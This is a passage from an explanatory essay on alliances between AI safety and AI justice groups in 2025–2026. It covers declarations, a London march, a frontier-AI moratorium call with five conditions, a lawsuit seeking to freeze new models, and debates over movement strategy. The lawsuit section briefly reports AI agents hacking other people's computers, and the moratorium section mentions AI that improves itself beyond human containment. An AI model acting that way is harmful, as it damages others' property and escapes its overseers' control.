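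The White House published its plan anyway. The coalition had set no specific target, so its most useful product may be the network among its members. Several of them have since joined campaigns alongside safety groups.

Broader statements followed. In October 2025 more than 800 public figures and experts called for a halt to developing superintelligence, citing unemployment and lost freedom as well as extinction, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). In March 2026 PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. So did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation. The declaration shows that these groups are willing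 to appear together, but endorsing it required little of them, since few organisations oppose keeping humans in charge.

The London march was more demanding. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a group that a former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion had started a few months earlier. PauseAI wants a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, while Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI develops. Pull the Plug counted 500 people across the march and the discussions afterwards. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

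PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything." Transformer describes illustrators worried about companies copying their work, a musician who wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI, and a computer scientist worried about extinction. In the speeches, these concerns mostly coexisted, with PauseAI's leaders covering extinction and others covering corporate power. The small discussion groups at the end, which welcomed disagreement, came closer to bridging. The labs have not paused, and assemblies of the kind Pull the Plug wants have rarely made progress in other movements.

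DAIR took a different approach with the AI Resist List, a public database launched in May 2026 with the British group We and AI and the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Canada. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes entries including Kenya's Data Labelers Association and a Japanese union that pressed IBM to disclose the data its AI used to help set wages. The union's case ended in a favourable agreement. In Chile, residents of a town near Santiago posed as a chatbot for 12 hours and answered 25,000 prompts to make people think about the downsides of data centres.

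Molnar draws four demands from the list: transparency, participation, protection for people throughout the supply chain, and public control of AI infrastructure. None of the projects she describes is about loss of control over AI. The list is a directory, and being on it doesn't commit anyone to a joint campaign. But a safety group could use it to start looking for partners, especially outside the United States and Europe. Nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region come from poorer countries.

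### The call for a moratorium

Safety groups and justice groups moved much closer in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him, as AFP's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) reported. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say." But in Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), she urged people to believe that the technology is dangerous and wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts and affected communities.

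On 29 September more than 60 organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on "frontier AI", meaning advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. That figure, from Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, includes both organisations and experts. The signatories work on issues including labour, racial justice, gender, the environment and civil liberties. The full text is in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

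They want governments to stop the development, financing and sale of frontier AI and negotiate a binding treaty, companies to stop work, and investors to stop paying for it. The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

1. Independent assessors certify each model against international safety and human rights standards, including whether people can contain it and shut it down.
2. Companies disclose what they spend on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
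3. Companies prevent harm to people and the environment throughout their supply chains, and executives can face criminal charges if they do not.
4. Governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself too fast for people to contain.
5. Governments strictly control the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The first and third conditions largely connect the two sides as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend, because a company would have to satisfy both before it could resume. The fourth is a safety demand. Five days earlier, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three safety organisations had asked governments to limit self-improving AI. The statement also listed systematic human rights violations among the dangers. No government has imposed the moratorium.

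The moratorium call is strong evidence that many justice advocates no longer see talk of extinction as a distraction, but it does not represent all of them. On 2 October a separate coalition of 80 organisations and experts endorsed MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance*, an open letter that starts from human rights. The moratorium call also relies partly on the labs' warnings, which it describes as a "significant admission". If the labs withdrew those warnings, the call's signatories would need independent evidence of the danger.

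### The November lawsuit

On 12 November four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, describes the plaintiffs as a coalition of online safety and consumer groups: Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the freeze to last until safety rules and public accountability are in place. Public Citizen had also joined the People's AI Action Plan.

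The plaintiffs are suing under California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as the computers that AI agents have hacked. They also say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with these dangers, which matters because the law generally lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property themselves.

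The suit combines present and future harm better than most joint statements. The plaintiffs cite cyberattacks by AI both as damage that has already happened and as evidence that the companies may lose control altogether. In their complaint, they also object to companies treating dangerous development "as inevitable", the attitude that the AI Resist List set out to challenge.

The case was three weeks old in early December, and no ruling had been reported. A court may be reluctant to halt an entire industry under a consumer protection law. Even if the plaintiffs win, a California order against five companies would not bind developers elsewhere. But if the case lasts long enough, the plaintiffs might obtain internal documents that would help both safety groups and justice groups.

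### Whether to build a mass movement

Supporters of a broad movement argue that Congress will pass laws on AI with or without safety advocates. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that whichever organised groups take part will shape those laws, and that safety advocates who avoid politics will find their concerns left out. People already harmed by AI also have more reason to keep fighting than people who worry about it in the abstract.

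A British example supports the idea that a campaign about one harm can lead to a much broader law. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned about the material Instagram had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The resulting public concern helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers many other harms. A petition to repeal the act gathered more than half a million signatures, but Parliament kept the act and has since strengthened it. The act's supporters attribute this to the large number of voters who care about child safety.

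The step from child safety to extinction risk is longer, though. The British act expanded from one kind of harmful content to others on the same platforms. California's Adam's Law also followed a teenager's death, but it governs how chatbots interact with users and does nothing to stop a lab from losing control of a model. Campaigners would have to connect the two issues themselves.

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that such a movement would probably fail. Movements need a simple demand that stays the same for years, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement formed to stop AI development at the level of GPT-4 would now be defending an unworkable demand. Campaigners for road safety can also count deaths and change tactics when the numbers stop improving, whereas AI safety campaigners could not see whether the risk of extinction was falling. Leicht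 expects a safety movement to drift towards more popular causes, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies.

Leicht also fears that organising the public would make existing support look fake. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws for ten years. He says this happened because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If wealthy safety donors had organised it, the industry could have dismissed it as astroturfing, a paid campaign posing as a grassroots one.

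The moratorium call partly answers Leicht's first objection, which he made in 2025. It would require certification and the ability to shut a model down, but it doesn't name a model or an amount of computing power, so its conditions won't go out of date as quickly. His warning about astroturfing remains persuasive, since people reacted badly when they discovered that OpenAI had secretly funded a child safety coalition.

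His alternative is a set of narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular concern. His example is Encode, which built its reputation as a youth organisation and worked on laws against sexual images of children. Unions could speak about work and artists about copyright, and the groups could form alliances for one bill at a time. These smaller alliances would avoid much of the drift, but a bill that needs the support of millions of voters may require a larger one.

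### When an ally can settle

Justice groups can win what they want without reducing the risk of extinction. People living near a data centre may accept a cleaner power plant, and creators may accept royalties. Masley also doubts that blocking data centres slows AI much.

A joint campaign could even make AI more dangerous if it succeeded. When artists began protesting against image generators in late 2022, one effective altruist warned safety advocates against siding with them just to slow AI down. The effective altruist argued that strict copyright rules might leave labs with only very old text to train on and keep safety researchers from data they need. Such rules could also be hard to replace with better ones once they were law. A climate organiser replied that the artists would campaign anyway, so safety advocates should offer them a well-designed proposal and see who accepts. The organiser's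 approach is better because safety advocates would learn what the artists want instead of assuming they would reject the proposal.

Justice groups face the same danger in reverse. A law could require labs to keep their models under control without helping the people who label the data or breathe the exhaust. Some rules could also strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. Greer wants laws that don't undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies. But many safety advocates want limits on releasing powerful models openly, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The two sides should discuss this disagreement before they draft a bill together.

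### Party politics

A broad alliance can lose support by becoming one party's cause. American campaigners often cite the example of climate policy, where support for action came to depend heavily on party. The People's AI Action Plan directly attacked President Trump's agenda, which made sense for its supporters but would make them awkward partners for a group trying to persuade Republicans. The Democrats won back Congress in November, which may tempt safety advocates to work with only one party.

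*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* offers some protection. Its signatories include the Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Such partners can disagree about abortion or taxes as long as they keep those subjects out of the joint campaign, which may be hard for a group whose members expect it to speak about them.

### Money and distrust

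Some justice groups don't trust money from safety donors. Remmelt Ellen wrote in 2025 that leaders working against AI's harms were suspicious of a movement that was friendly with technology executives and took large sums from them. He said that a fund had suddenly cancelled a grant it had promised, for unexplained political reasons. The recipient could have gone public, but instead cut ties with the safety community.

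Ellen named neither the fund nor the recipient, so nobody else can check the story. He also said that grants from such donors usually come with few conditions. But a donor who can withdraw a promised grant for political reasons has power over the recipient, even if the donor almost never uses it. A safety donor who wants justice groups as partners could pay the whole grant at the start, publish the terms and promise not to take the money back over a disagreement. Justice groups that still refuse the money could join a campaign without it.

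### Violence at the fringe

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. Transformer reports that he had written about extinction risk and had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack. Within two days, police also arrested two people over a shooting at the same house, who apparently had no connection to the 20-year-old.

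Each group in an alliance can be blamed for the worst act that the public associates with any of them. A nurses' union that marches with PauseAI may be asked about the actions of someone it has never heard of. Careless language adds to the risk. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its head of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words.

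But the attack isn't a good reason to avoid organising the public. Many of the people who celebrated it online had no connection with AI safety, so anger at AI executives exists even without a movement. *Transformer* argues that organised politics gives that anger a peaceful outlet, and that decades of climate campaigning did not produce a wave of attacks on oil executives. This is plausible but hard to prove. Partners can at least agree on a code of non-violence before their first event, and decide who will speak for them if somebody breaks it.

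### A test for a sound alliance

Before joining a campaign, each partner should ask whether it would still support the shared demand if the others got what they wanted. If some partners would stop, a company can break up the alliance by satisfying them first. The answers below are predictions, and the groups themselves could give better ones.

| Shared demand | What a company or government might offer | Who would probably keep going |
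|---|---|---|
| Stop a data centre | Clean power and lower bills for the neighbours | The safety group, alone |
| Stop labs training on artists' work without consent | Royalties | Artists who want the right to refuse, and perhaps the safety group |
| Let everyone who works on AI warn the public | Freedom for lab employees but not for contractors | Data workers, and safety groups that made contractors part of their demand |
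| Keep the moratorium until labs meet all five conditions | Proof that people can control the models | Labour and human rights groups, and safety groups that meant what they signed |

A demand that fails the test can still be worth supporting briefly, for example when neighbours need help opposing a polluting power plant. But a safety group that joins them should not tell its donors that it is building a coalition to prevent extinction.

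Careful drafting can help a demand become law. If a law on confidentiality agreements protected contractors' staff, such as data labellers, as well as lab employees, a company could not satisfy its engineers while still preventing the labellers from speaking out. Data workers and safety groups would both have a reason to reject a weaker bill.

The November plaintiffs will face the test if any of the five companies offers to settle. Some might accept better protection for children, and others compensation for cyberattacks, but neither would give the coalition the freeze it asked for. The plaintiffs should agree now on the minimum they would accept together and on how much notice any of them must give before settling alone.
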